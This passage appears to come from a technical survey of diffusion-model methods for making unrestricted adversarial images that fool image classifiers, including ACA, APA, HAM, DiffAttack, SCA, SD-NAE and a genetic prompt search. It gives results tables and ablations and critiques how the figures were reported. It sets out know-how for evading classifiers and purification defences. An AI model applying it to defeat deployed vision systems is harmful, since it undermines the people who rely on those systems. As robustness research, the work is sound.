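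Changing the starting noise can push pixel values below 0 or above 1. ACA uses a steep tanh function to bring these values to within about 0.0001 of the valid range. Unlike simple clipping, this function has a nonzero gradient outside the range, although the gradient is negligible more than a few thousandths beyond the edge. The published formula for values above 1 appears to be missing a term, because as printed it would make an overbright pixel almost black. In an ablation with the vision transformer ViT-B as surrogate, momentum clearly improved transfer to other classifiers, and adding the tanh function improved it a little further.

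### ACA's results

Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs and tested the results on six convolutional networks and four transformers. They counted any misclassified image as a success, including the roughly 7% that classifiers got wrong before the attack. The table compares their success rates (%) with those of NCF, which transferred best among the eight earlier attacks they tested.

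| Surrogate | ACA against the surrogate | ACA, average of nine other classifiers | NCF, average of nine other classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileViT-S | 89.8 | 56.9 | 40.9 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 93.1 | 54.4 | 40.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 88.3 | 59.5 | 41.9 |
| ViT-B | 87.7 | 58.7 | 35.4 |

ACA is not especially strong against a classifier whose gradients it can use. A texture attack called tAdv fooled the same four surrogates 93.5% to 99.9% of the time, but its images fooled other classifiers only 19% to 26% of the time. ACA's advantage is in transfer, particularly between different architectures. ACA images made against ResNet-50 fooled the transformer Swin-B 51.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for NCF. Against MobileNet-v2, a convolutional network like ResNet-50, NCF did slightly better, at 71.2% to ACA's 69.3%.

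Defences designed for small pixel changes offered little protection. With ViT-B as the surrogate, ACA's success rate averaged 58.1% over eleven defences, including adversarially trained networks and methods that clean the image before classification, while NCF's averaged 31.2%. Putting DiffPure in front of an Inception-v3 network raised ACA's success rate from 59.8% to 63.7%. It also raised the network's error on clean photographs from 6.8% to 15.4%, so the purifier itself probably caused some of the misclassifications counted as ACA successes.

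Chen and colleagues measured image quality with five automatic scores that need no reference image. ACA's images scored higher than the original photographs on all five, for example 5.54 against 5.15 on NIMA, a network trained to predict how people rate photographs. Chen and colleagues suggest that ACA's changes resemble the retouching common in the datasets such scores are based on. The results are evidence that the images look attractive, but the scores don't measure whether an image still resembles its original photograph or even contains the same object.

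### Whether the search keeps the photograph

The main objection to latent search is that it generates a new picture instead of editing the photograph. A small change in the starting noise passes through every denoising step, so the final image can differ in layout and objects as well as texture. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ACA sometimes changes the main subject, but do not say how often. They suggest that BLIP-2 may have captioned the photograph poorly in those cases.

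In *ObjectAdv*, Zhao, Liang and colleagues tested how much of ACA's success depends on large changes by discarding images with a PSNR of 22 or less. Their own attack alters only the region of the main object. PSNR measures pixel difference on a logarithmic scale, where higher means closer, and 22 corresponds to a typical difference of about 20 on the 0-to-255 scale. The images ACA made to attack ResNet-50 averaged 18.1, a typical difference of about 32.

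With this filter, success against ResNet-50 fell from 90.0% to 12.5% for ACA and from 96.3% to 54.2% for DiffAttack, but barely changed for ObjectAdv, from 99.2% to 98.5%. The filtered figures appear to be shares of all the images, so ACA's 12.5% means that few of its images passed the filter, not that the ones that passed were weak. Zhao and colleagues conclude that unreasonable distortion accounts for most of the high transfer rates of earlier attacks.

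Zhao and colleagues' PSNR filter tests how closely an image matches the photograph, which is stricter than the definition of an unrestricted adversarial example requires. A beach photograph whose sky has turned from blue to orange would probably fail, although people would still see a beach. The success rate of AdvDiff, which makes images without copying any photograph, fell from 98.8% to 1.2% under this filter. Zhao and colleagues also tried a filter that required an FID below 45, and ACA kept 80.2% success under it. FID cannot score a single image, so it is unclear how they used it to select images. The PSNR result therefore shows that ACA rarely returns a close copy, but not how often the original class disappears.

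ACA's own transfer results are also ambiguous on this point. Its images made against ResNet-50 fooled the nine other classifiers between 51.9% and 69.3% of the time, while NCF's rates varied more widely, from 19.8% to 71.2%. Chen and colleagues attribute ACA's consistency to an image's place among natural images, which they say determines how well it transfers, regardless of the classifier's architecture. But images that had lost their original subject would produce the same pattern, because every good classifier would disagree with the old label.

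### APA: fitting the model to the photograph first

Jiang and colleagues, who include Zhaoyu Chen and several other members of the ACA team, argue that ACA's single search combines two conflicting goals. The image must resemble the photograph and also transfer to other classifiers, and the easiest way to improve transfer is to give up some resemblance. They call this reward hacking, meaning that the optimiser scores well by exploiting its objective. Their method, APA (Adversary Preferences Alignment), handles the two goals in sequence.

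The first stage trains the diffusion model on the given photograph. It freezes the original weights and trains a LoRA, a set of small matrices added to them, using the ordinary noise-prediction loss at random noise levels. Measuring the finished image's similarity to the photograph would require a full sampling run for every update, so APA uses denoising accuracy at each step as a substitute.

ACA's tuned embeddings reproduce the photograph along a single path, whereas the LoRA learns to recover it from many different noisy versions. With the LoRA, a disturbed starting noise should therefore still produce something like the original, as Jiang and colleagues show in example images. After this stage, regenerated photographs had an SSIM of 0.85 with the originals and fooled classifiers 7.6% of the time, only slightly more than the 6.83% for clean photographs.

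The second stage searches over the starting noise with momentum and sign steps, as ACA does, but without a similarity term in the loss. It also makes two additions:

- During the last 10 denoising steps, the surrogate's gradient shifts the noise prediction, much as in classifier guidance. The classifier sees a mixture of the original latent and the clean-image estimate, $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+(1-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t})\,\hat z_{0|t}$. On the schedule of Ho and colleagues, the original makes up 58% of the mixture at step 200, and its share shrinks as the estimate becomes more reliable.
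- To avoid overfitting to the surrogate, the gradient for the starting noise averages over several images. Each is a blend of the finished image with one of the intermediate estimates, followed by random padding, resizing and brightness changes.

One version, APA-SG, uses ACA's gradient shortcut. The other, APA-GC, computes the gradient through the denoising steps and uses 10 inversion steps instead of 50.

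An ablation with ResNet-50 as surrogate measured average success against the nine other classifiers:

| Version | Transfer success (%) |
|---|---|
| Search over starting noise only | 48.3 |
| With guidance in the last steps | 54.9 |
| With averaging over blended images | 62.4 |
| With both (APA-SG) | 75.3 |
| With both and full gradients (APA-GC) | 88.0 |

The version in the first row is close to ACA, except that a LoRA keeps the image from drifting, and its transfer rate is below ACA's 59.5%. This fits the suspicion that part of ACA's transfer comes from letting the image drift. The comparison is not clean, though, because APA lets each noise entry move by up to 0.4, four times ACA's limit. APA's ten steps of 0.04 add up to exactly 0.4, so this limit never stops the search.

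APA's images resemble the photographs more closely than ACA's. LPIPS was 0.37 for ACA, 0.25 for APA-SG and 0.23 for APA-GC, and SSIM was 0.61, 0.67 and 0.69. The first stage alone reached an SSIM of 0.85, so the attack stage undoes much of the consistency gained there. Jiang and colleagues also report that guiding more of the denoising steps strengthens the attack and lowers image quality. Optimizing for consistency first and the attack second improves the trade-off between them but does not remove it.

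To test the two-stage sequence, they built a one-stage version that drops the LoRA and adds a penalty of weight $\lambda$ on the distance from the original to the attack objective. As $\lambda$ increased, SSIM rose and transfer fell, and the two-stage method gave better combinations of the two. The trade-off between SSIM and transfer is weak evidence of reward hacking, because any weighted sum of competing goals would show it. The two-stage method's advantage is better support for the design, although the comparison tests the LoRA and the separation of goals together.

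### Perturbing several states along the path

ACA makes one change at the start and then lets the sampler run. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation*, argue that this suits diffusion models poorly because errors from the initial change accumulate uncorrected over later steps. They compared the model's noise predictions along the original and attacked paths by taking inner products. For single-point attacks, the predictions diverged as sampling went on and differed most at the last step.

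Their attack, HAM (Hierarchical Attacks with Manifold Awareness), perturbs the latent at every step of a shorter path. It inverts the photograph on a 30-step schedule but starts the attack only 12 steps away from the clean image. It also records the clean latents $z^*_t$ along the way. At each of the 12 steps it does the following:

1. It simulates the rest of the denoising run from the current latent, classifies the resulting image, and adds the surrogate's gradient to a momentum term.
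2. It removes the part of that term that lies along the predicted noise, and moves the latent by a small amount in the sign of what remains.
3. It shifts and rescales each channel of the latent so that its mean and standard deviation match those of $z^*_t$.
4. It takes one ordinary DDIM step to the next latent.

The move in step 2 has size $s_t=s_T\sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_t)/(1-\bar\alpha_T)}$, with $s_T=0.035$, so it shrinks along with the noise. Step 3 keeps the spatial pattern of the perturbation while correcting its overall statistics. It takes almost no compute, but it is a loose check, since a latent can have the right mean and spread in each channel and still be unlike any the model was trained on.

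Step 2 uses the same projection as DPAC, because the predicted noise is parallel to the score. HAM then applies a sign function, which partly undoes the projection. In the earlier two-dimensional example, with the score at $(-3,-4)$ and the classifier's gradient at $(4,2)$, the projection left $(1.6,-1.2)$. Taking signs gives $(1,-1)$, which is no longer perpendicular to the score. The projection still helps, because $(1,-1)$ is much closer to perpendicular than $(1,1)$, the signs of the unprojected gradient.

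HAM also drops the text prompt. Wang and colleagues argue that an ambiguous caption can push the image away from the photograph, a problem Chen and colleagues suspected in ACA. Instead of the usual cross-attention to a prompt, HAM applies the network's self-attention a second time, so only the image's own features guide the denoising.

Wang and colleagues used an ImageNet set like ACA's and tested on ten classifiers: four convolutional networks, four transformers and two MLP-Mixers (networks without convolution or attention). The table compares LPIPS distance from the original photographs and average success against the nine classifiers other than the surrogate.

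| Surrogate | HAM success (%) | ACA success (%) | HAM LPIPS | ACA LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.6 | 63.9 | 0.197 | 0.725 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 67.6 | 61.6 | 0.206 | 0.724 |
| Inception-v3 | 56.1 | 62.3 | 0.204 | 0.713 |
| Swin-B | 63.4 | 63.2 | 0.202 | 0.731 |

The 10% to 20% improvement in transfer that Wang and colleagues report is a relative gain over DiffAttack. HAM transfers less than one percentage point better than ACA on average, and clearly worse with Inception-v3. Its main advantage over ACA is that its images stay much closer to the photograph. The LPIPS figures are only safe to compare within the table, because Jiang and colleagues measured 0.37 for ACA against ResNet-50 and Zhao and colleagues measured 0.34. HAM also took 21.6 seconds per image, compared with more than 200 for ACA on the same graphics card.

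Some of HAM's improved resemblance may come from its shorter path. If the 30 steps are evenly spaced, HAM starts at about step 400 of 1,000, where the photograph would still have a weight of about 0.44 under the schedule of Ho and colleagues. ACA starts from almost pure noise, so the sampler has to rebuild the whole layout. Comparing the two attacks does not separate the effect of perturbing several states from that of starting closer to the photograph.

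The ablation uses ResNet-50 as the surrogate and starts from a version that perturbs every step but uses ordinary prompt guidance. Replacing the prompt with repeated self-attention lowered FID from 69.7 to 62.9 without improving transfer. Adding momentum and the projection together improved transfer considerably, and matching the channel statistics improved both transfer and image quality. Wang and colleagues did not test momentum without the projection. According to their theorem, the gradient is nearly perpendicular to the predicted noise when backpropagated through the denoising steps. If so, the projection would have little to remove, and momentum may account for most of their combined improvement in transfer.

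## Steering attention and the inversion path

ACA, APA and HAM change the noise and let the denoising network run as usual. While it denoises, the network computes attention maps, which link each part of the picture to the words of the prompt and to the other parts. DiffAttack uses these maps in its attack and inverts the photograph only part of the way to noise. SCA inverts it all the way but stores a correction for every step, so that the image stays close to the photograph.

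### Cross-attention and self-attention

Stable Diffusion's denoising network treats the latent as a grid of $N\times N$ regions. In a cross-attention layer, each region has a feature vector $\phi(x_t)$ and each word of the prompt $C$ has a vector $\psi(C)$. Trained matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ turn these into queries and keys of length $d$, and the layer compares them:

$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad Q=\phi(x_t)W_Q,\quad K=\psi(C)W_K$$

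Each entry of $QK^\top$ is a score for how well one region matches one word. The softmax turns each region's scores into weights that add up to 1 over the words, and the layer uses these weights to mix information from the words into that region. The weights for a single word, laid out on the grid, form that word's attention map.

As a small example, take a picture with four regions, a fish in the top left and water elsewhere, and the prompt "a goldfish". Suppose that "a" scores 0 everywhere, while "goldfish" scores 2 in the fish region and −2 in the water. The weight for "goldfish" is then $e^2/(e^2+1)\approx 0.88$ on the fish and $e^{-2}/(e^{-2}+1)\approx 0.12$ on the water:

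$$A_{\text{goldfish}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.88&0.12\\0.12&0.12\end{pmatrix}$$

Self-attention uses the same formula, but the keys also come from the image, so each region gets a weight for every region, including itself. In the example, the three water regions would give most of their weight to one another, and the fish region would give most of its weight to itself. Moving the fish to another corner would change this pattern, but turning the water from blue to green would barely alter it. Self-attention maps therefore record the layout of a picture more than its colours.

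### How DiffAttack works

Jianqi Chen, Hao Chen and colleagues introduced DiffAttack in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023) and later expanded it for a journal. (They are a different team from Zhaoyu Chen's, which built ACA, and Xinquan Chen's, which built AdvDiffuser.) The attack has three stages:

1. It runs DDIM inversion on the photograph for only 5 steps of a 20-step schedule, which gives a partly noisy latent $x_t$.
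2. It tunes the embedding of the empty prompt, as ACA does, so that denoising from $x_t$ returns the photograph. The prompt is the name of the true class, or of the class that the surrogate predicts.
3. It adjusts $x_t$ over 30 iterations, denoising and classifying the image each time, to reduce a weighted sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal L=10\,\mathcal L_{\text{attack}}+10{,}000\,\mathcal L_{\text{transfer}}+100\,\mathcal L_{\text{structure}}$$

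- $\mathcal L_{\text{attack}}$ is the surrogate's cross-entropy loss for the true label with its sign reversed, so reducing it pushes the surrogate towards a mistake.
- $\mathcal L_{\text{transfer}}$ is the variance of the cross-attention map for the class name, averaged over the denoising steps. Reducing it spreads the attention evenly over the picture.
- $\mathcal L_{\text{structure}}$ is the squared difference between the current self-attention maps and those of an unaltered copy of $x_t$. Reducing it preserves the layout.

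The weight of 10,000 looks extreme, but the variance of numbers between 0 and 1 can never exceed 0.25 and is usually far smaller.

The transfer loss assumes that Stable Diffusion is also a kind of object recogniser, because it learned from a vast number of captioned images. If a change to the latent breaks the link between the word "goldfish" and the fish, it may also mislead other classifiers, including ones the attacker has never used. The map in the example above has a variance of about 0.11. Spreading the same total weight evenly would put 0.31 in every region and reduce the variance to 0, but so would a map with 0.88 everywhere. The loss therefore removes the contrast between object and background, which is a weaker effect than making the object unrecognisable to the diffusion model.

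DiffAttack sets no limit on the change to $x_t$. Its optimiser, AdamW, usually moves each entry by about the learning rate or less at each iteration, so with a rate of 0.01 and 30 iterations, entries should move by at most about 0.3. ACA's limit is 0.1 and APA's is 0.4.

### DiffAttack's transfer and image quality

Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images, resized to 224 by 224 pixels, and tested them on five convolutional networks, four transformers and two MLP-Mixers. The eleven classifiers averaged 89.4% accuracy on the unaltered images. The table gives the average accuracy on the attacked images for the ten classifiers other than the surrogate, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. S2I-FGSM is a pixel attack that varies the image's frequency content as it computes gradients and changes no pixel by more than 16/255. NCF is the colour attack that ACA was also compared with.

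| Surrogate | DiffAttack accuracy (%) | S2I-FGSM accuracy (%) | NCF accuracy (%) | DiffAttack FID | S2I-FGSM FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39.2 | 40.9 | 57.8 | 62.6 | 79.8 |
| VGG-19 | 38.2 | 49.0 | 59.7 | 63.9 | 82.9 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 40.5 | 50.5 | 58.6 | 62.9 | 79.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 65.4 | 67.8 | 66.2 | 62.3 | 72.5 |
| ConvNeXt | 22.2 | 20.5 | 53.5 | 73.3 | 99.4 |
| Swin-B | 38.8 | 41.1 | 56.3 | 65.5 | 68.2 |

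DiffAttack transferred better than all seven rival attacks with four of the six surrogates. The margin was about ten points with VGG-19 and MobileNet-v2 and under two with ResNet-50 and Swin-B. With Inception-v3, the pixel attack PI-FGSM did clearly better, reducing accuracy to 58.4%, but its FID was 92.5.

The unaltered photographs have an FID of 57.8 in this test because the sample is small, so DiffAttack's scores of 62 to 66 with most surrogates are close to the best that could be expected of any attack. Chen and colleagues say that their attack is consistently the least perceptible. This is nearly right, but with ConvNeXt as the surrogate, NCF had a lower FID than DiffAttack (67.0 against 73.3).

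DiffAttack is weaker than pixel attacks against the surrogate itself. It left ResNet-50 with 3.7% accuracy and Inception-v3 with 13.9%, while the pixel attacks left essentially none. These different starting points complicate the results for defences that clean an image before classification. Chen and colleagues measured how many points of accuracy each defence restored to Inception-v3, and the gains were smallest under DiffAttack. DiffPure restored 13.9 points under DiffAttack, 21.5 under PI-FGSM and 47.0 under S2I-FGSM. But Inception-v3's final accuracy was 27.8% under DiffAttack and 21.5% under PI-FGSM, so PI-FGSM still fooled it more often after purification.

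Chen and colleagues also tried 200 aerial photographs from the UC Merced dataset, which look unlike most of Stable Diffusion's training images. With ResNet-50 as surrogate, the other three classifiers kept 62.2% accuracy under DiffAttack and 77.2% under S2I-FGSM. With ViT-B as surrogate, neither attack transferred much (86.7% and 87.8%, from about 91% before the attack). ResNet-50 itself kept 44.5% accuracy under DiffAttack, compared with 3.7% on ImageNet. Searching through a diffusion model seems to find fewer ways to fool a classifier when the model was trained on few similar images.

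### What each part of DiffAttack contributes

The ablations used Inception-v3 as surrogate. Chen and colleagues first removed the diffusion model and attacked the pixels directly, then added the parts of DiffAttack back:

| Version | Average accuracy of the other ten classifiers (%) |
|---|---|
| Pixels only, changes up to 16/255 | 74.5 |
| Latent, no prompt | 70.0 |
| Latent, with the class name as prompt | 66.5 |
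| With the cross-attention loss as well | 65.4 |

Attacking the latent accounts for about half the improvement, and attacking the prompt for more than a third. The cross-attention loss, the most original part of the method, adds 1.1 points. On four classifiers trained to resist attacks, the latent attack without that loss cut average accuracy from 68.0% to 46.9%. The results support the claim that diffusion models help attacks transfer, but they are much weaker evidence that misleading the model's attention is the reason.

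Chen and colleagues call the cross-attention loss an "implicit" ensemble, comparing it to attacks that use several surrogates at once. They tested the comparison by replacing the loss with a real second surrogate. With VGG-19 as the main surrogate, swapping the loss for a CLIP classifier lowered the accuracy of the other classifiers only from 38.2% to 37.3%. Swapping the loss for ResNet-50 lowered accuracy from 40.1% to 27.1%, averaged over the nine classifiers that were not surrogates. An ordinary second classifier therefore makes the attack transfer much better than the cross-attention loss does, although the loss needs no extra network.

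Two further experiments with attention failed. In one, Chen and colleagues used the class name's cross-attention map as a mask, so that only the object could change. LPIPS fell from 0.126 to about 0.064, but the accuracy of the other classifiers rose from 65.4% to between 73.3% and 76.5%, depending on the type of mask. Much of DiffAttack's effect must therefore come from changes to the background, which classifiers also use to recognise objects.

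The other experiment pushed the image towards the surrogate's next most likely classes and shifted attention from the true class's name to the names of those classes. With the top five classes in the prompt, Inception-v3's accuracy fell from 13.9% to 5.9%, but the other classifiers' average accuracy rose from 65.4% to 69.1%. Chen and colleagues suggest that aiming for particular wrong labels narrows the search.

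### SCA: storing the noise of every step

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SCA*, blame ACA's distortions partly on DDIM inversion, which only approximates the path back to noise. Their Semantic-Consistent Unrestricted Adversarial Attack uses the random sampler instead and records the random part of each step. It works as follows:

1. For every step $t$, it uses the shortcut formula to make a noisy version $x_t$ of the photograph directly, with fresh, independent noise each time.
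2. It computes the noise map that would take the sampler exactly from one version to the next,

$$z_t=\frac{x_{t-1}-\hat\mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

where $\hat\mu_t$ is the mean that the diffusion model predicts for $x_{t-1}$.
3. It keeps all the maps $z_t$ fixed and searches for a small change to $x_T$ alone.

Without an attack, the sampler retraces the recorded path because $\hat\mu_t+\sigma_t z_t$ equals the recorded $x_{t-1}$ by construction. Only the autoencoder loses some detail. DDIM could not work this way because it sets $\sigma_t=0$, which leaves no noise term to store information about the path.

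The maps also keep the image close to the photograph during the attack. Suppose a latent entry should be 0.90 at the next step, the model predicts 0.70 and $\sigma_t=0.1$, so the stored value is $z_t=2$. If the attack shifts the prediction to 0.72, the stored noise still adds 0.20 and the entry becomes 0.92. These corrections encode the photograph, so the sampler receives information about it at every step, whereas ACA depends on the starting noise, the caption and the tuned embeddings. The independent noise in step 1 strengthens the effect because it makes neighbouring versions differ more than they would in an ordinary sampling run, so the maps contain larger corrections.

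SCA takes its prompt from LLaVA-NeXT, a multimodal language model that describes the photograph in detail. It searches with ACA's settings but without the penalty on distance from the photograph. SCA also uses a faster sampler, DPM-Solver++, which combines predictions from two neighbouring steps and needs only 10 to 20 steps. With so few steps, ACA's gradient shortcut worked badly, so SCA estimates the gradient from the effect of small random changes to $x_T$. With ViT-B as surrogate, this raised the average success rate over five classifiers, including ViT-B, from 30.7% to 63.2%.

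### SCA's gains over ACA

On 1,000 ImageNet images, SCA's results were much closer to the originals than ACA's:

| Measure | ACA | SCA |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS (lower is closer) | 0.597 | 0.136 |
| SSIM (higher is closer) | 0.514 | 0.816 |
| PSNR (higher is closer) | 11.0 | 20.6 |
| Similarity of CLIP image features (higher is closer) | 0.744 | 0.890 |

The direction of the gap is convincing, but its size is less certain. Other teams' LPIPS figures for ACA differ widely, and its images had a higher PSNR in the test by Zhao and colleagues. SCA also did not score best on every measure. Several colour and texture attacks had SSIM values above 0.9, although they transferred far less often.

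Pan and colleagues report that SCA took 9.85 seconds per image on an Nvidia A100, compared with 125.33 seconds for ACA. They credit the new inversion and the faster sampler for the speedup. SCA also skips the embedding updates that ACA needs for each photograph, which should save a good deal of time. The "12 times faster" in their abstract compares SCA only with ACA, and four of the older attacks were faster than SCA.

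The reported transfer rates make SCA look stronger than it is. SCA's averages include its success against the surrogate, while ACA's leave it out. Recalculating SCA's averages over the other nine classifiers removes most of the difference:

| Surrogate | ACA, nine others (%) | SCA as reported (%) | SCA, nine others (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileViT-S | 56.9 | 60.9 | 57.5 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 54.4 | 58.4 | 54.5 |
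| ResNet-50 | 59.5 | 62.6 | 59.3 |
| ViT-B | 58.7 | 61.8 | 58.7 |

SCA transfers as well as ACA while changing the photograph much less.

The benefit of the detailed caption is less well established. Pan and colleagues illustrate it with a photograph of a coffee cup. A long description from LLaVA-NeXT kept the scene largely intact, while a short caption from BLIP-2 let it change more. With no prompt, the image hardly changed because the stored noise alone was enough to undo the attack. The prompt therefore helps the attack succeed as well as preserving the photograph's content. DiffAttack also transferred less well without a prompt, but HAM dropped the prompt without losing transfer.

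### How far to invert

An attack that perturbs a latent close to the clean image leaves the diffusion model few steps in which to change anything. One that starts from nearly pure noise gives the model enough steps to rebuild the whole scene. Chen and colleagues chose a short inversion because earlier research had found that diffusion models settle layout in the early denoising steps and fine detail in the later ones. Their ablation with Inception-v3 shows how much this choice matters:

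| Version | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 steps inverted | 97.9 | 0.372 |
| 5 of 20 steps inverted | 66.7 | 0.142 |
| 5 steps, with the self-attention loss | 63.5 | 0.131 |
| 5 steps, with the self-attention loss and tuned embeddings | 62.3 | 0.126 |

Halving the inversion depth improved image quality far more than the self-attention loss and the tuned embeddings combined. The noise level reached matters more than the number of steps. When Chen and colleagues kept 5 inversion steps but shortened the full schedule to 10, the structure of the image changed completely. If the steps are evenly spaced, 5 of 10 and 10 of 20 both reach about step 500 of 1,000, where the photograph has a weight of 0.28 on the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, compared with about 0.72 at 5 of 20.

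Keeping the image closer to the original weakens the attack. With VGG-19 as surrogate, removing DiffAttack's structure controls lowered the other classifiers' accuracy from 38.2% to 25.5% but raised LPIPS from 0.150 to 0.279. Chen and colleagues count the short inversion, the self-attention loss and the tuned embeddings among these controls, so these differences can't be attributed to inversion depth alone. Reducing the inversion steps from 5 to 4 weakened the attack and made the change to the image less visible.

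When Zhao and colleagues applied a PSNR filter, ACA's success fell far more than DiffAttack's. This is also consistent with a short inversion keeping the result closer to the photograph.

SCA shows that a deep inversion can preserve the photograph if the sampler keeps receiving information about it along the way. Its stored noise serves much the same purpose as DiffAttack's short path and has a similar drawback, since the version without a prompt could not fool the classifier at all. Pan and colleagues did not compare SCA with DiffAttack, so it is unclear which allows a stronger attack for the same amount of visible change.

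## Changing the prompt, its embedding or the editing instruction

DiffAttack, SCA and the other attacks on photographs fix the prompt and change the noise. An attacker can instead leave the sampler alone and change the prompt, its embedding or the editing instruction. A diffusion model turns almost any sensible request into a plausible picture, so a picture that fools the classifier this way should still look natural. The change should also be one that a caption or an editing instruction could describe, such as fog or a new background, which would make the classifier's weakness easier to understand.

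Methods differ in how close the attacker's controls are to ordinary language. SD-NAE changes the numbers that represent one word, and the prompt search of Zhu and colleagues changes the words themselves. Instruct2Attack takes a written edit and adjusts how strongly it acts, while SemDiff adjusts named attributes inside the denoising network. (NatADiff's prompt naming two classes is only a supplement to a classifier gradient.)

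### Moving the embedding of one word

Stable Diffusion splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector for each one. A text encoder then combines these token embeddings into the text embedding that the cross-attention layers use. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SD-NAE*, alter only the token embedding of the class name. Write $e$ for the original vector, $\hat e$ for the altered one and $G(z,\hat e)$ for the picture that the model generates from starting noise $z$. The attack minimises

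$$\mathcal L\big(f(G(z,\hat e)),\,y_a\big)+\lambda\,R(\hat e,e)$$

The first term is the classifier's cross-entropy loss for a chosen wrong label $y_a$. For an untargeted attack, it is the negative of the loss for the true label. The second term penalises distance from the original vector, to keep the picture in its class. The noise, the rest of the prompt and all the networks stay fixed.

Lin and colleagues say that $\lambda$ can often be zero in practice, because a short search can't move the vector far. They used 20 steps of the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001, so each entry should move by at most about 0.02. To test small moves, they shifted a class embedding along a random direction by up to 0.025 per entry, and the image kept its subject when the shift was small. This is a mild test, because the attack instead follows a direction chosen to change the classifier's answer.

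One of their classes was broccoli, and the attack on it goes as follows:

1. The prompt is "An image of a broccoli". From random noise, 20 DDIM steps at a guidance scale of 7.5 give a picture of 128 by 128 pixels, which ResNet-50 labels correctly.
2. The gradient of the loss passes back from ResNet-50 through the decoder, the denoising steps and the text encoder to the vector for "broccoli".
3. Adam moves each entry of that vector by about 0.001, and the same noise now produces a slightly different picture.
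4. The search repeats this up to 20 times. Over all classes, the first misclassified picture took 9.66 steps on average, by which point no entry should have moved by much more than 0.01.
5. A person checks that the misclassified picture still shows broccoli.

Of the 400 pictures generated during the broccoli searches, 24 (6%) did not look like normal broccoli, compared with 8 of 100 generated with the original embedding. The attack therefore did not make odd pictures more common for this class.

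In the full experiment, 43.5% of 200 searches succeeded, across 10 ImageNet classes with 20 starting noises each. This is lower than the rates above 90% reported for other attacks, but Lin and colleagues used a stricter test. They kept only classes that ResNet-50 recognised at least 90% of the time in generated pictures, chose ten with unambiguous meanings, and began every search from a correctly classified picture. To count as a success, the resulting picture also had to show the intended class. They judged this themselves, so the check was not independent.

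They also tried optimizing other inputs in the same setup. Searching over the starting noise succeeded 10% of the time, and searching over the whole text embedding 20%. They suggest that gradients propagate poorly to the noise through many denoising steps, and that some of the changes to the text embedding go to tokens irrelevant to the class. The step size could also explain the result for the noise. If that search used the same learning rate, each entry could move by only about 0.02. ACA allows five times as much and fools its surrogate nearly 90% of the time.

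The comparison with GANs is puzzling. Lin and colleagues ran the attack of Song and colleagues on BigGAN and reached a 14.0% success rate against ResNet-50, while the same attack, also on BigGAN, reached 96.8% in the AdvDiff experiments. Lin and colleagues report that some of their GAN images barely changed and others turned into nonsense. The two experiments define success differently, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

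SD-NAE takes about a minute and 22 GB of GPU memory to generate one small image. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) adds momentum to the optimization and reports a 79% misclassification rate, 35% better than the previous best method. If the 35% is in percentage points, the previous best method could be SD-NAE.

### Searching for readable prompts

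In *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) search over the words of the prompt. Words are discrete, so there is no small step from "sunny" to "foggy" and no gradient to follow, but the attacker needs no access to the image generator's internals. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish attacks that exploit a diffusion model's gradients from those that use the model only to render pictures, and this attack is in the second group. Zhu and colleagues ran it mainly on Midjourney, a commercial generator with hidden weights.

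The prompts follow a template. For animals it has slots for number, colour, appearance, gesture, background, weather and viewing angle, and the weather slot, for example, offers eight words. The name of the animal never changes. For a prompt $p$, the search maximises

$$\mathrm{ASR}(p)+\lambda\,\mathrm{SEM}(p),\qquad \lambda=0.1$$

Here $\mathrm{ASR}(p)$ is the share of pictures from prompt $p$ that the classifier gets wrong. $\mathrm{SEM}(p)$ is the CLIP cosine similarity between the picture and a plain description such as "a photo of a cat", and it helps keep the animal in the picture.

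A genetic algorithm runs the search, starting by scoring 20 random prompts per animal. High-scoring prompts are more likely to become parents, and a new prompt takes each word from one of its two parents. Each word also has a 1% chance of changing at random. In every generation, the algorithm deletes two of the worst prompt's words from the vocabulary. In a test, this cut the number of queries needed to reach a 70% success rate from 201 to 127. The main runs lasted eight generations.

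Zhu and colleagues then generated 160 pictures of each of ten animals and classified them with two versions of ResNet-101, one trained on ImageNet and the other trained further on Animals-10, a balanced set of photographs of the same animals. The table shows the percentage of pictures that each version misclassified.

| Prompts | ImageNet classifier | Classifier fine-tuned on Animals-10 |
|---|---|---|
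| Plain request for the animal | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Random words in the template | 36.5 | 29.3 |
| Combinatorial testing | 37.6 | 31.5 |
| Genetic search | 84.7 | 85.7 |

Combinatorial testing is a software engineering method for systematically covering combinations of settings. The random-word row matters most for interpreting the others, because it shows that about a third of the pictures fooled the classifier before any search. This happened because the template describes odd scenes. The search adds roughly another 50 percentage points.

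Unlike attacks on noise or latents, this search produces prompts that people can read. Among 198 misclassified pictures from the most successful prompts, 61.0% had "green" as the colour in their prompt, 53.3% had "stretching" as the gesture, 50.5% had "two" as the number and 81.8% had "foggy" or "humid" as the weather. Zhu and colleagues wrote 12 new prompts with such words, and the classifier misclassified 72.9% of the 48 resulting pictures.

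They also tested the words without the generator by searching Google for photographs with phrases such as "A cat is stretching". ResNet-101 misclassified 42.0% of 50 results, compared with 14.0% of 50 photographs found with random words. The samples are small and the search engine chose the photographs, but a gap of 21 errors to 7 is large enough to take seriously. A classifier that assigns people to racial groups also made more errors on pictures generated with these words, misclassifying 53.3% of 120, compared with 25.0% with random words.

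Pictures made to fool a ResNet also fooled eleven other networks, including two with adversarial training, 86% to 92% of the time. As with ACA, one reason for the high rates could be that some pictures no longer show the original subject.

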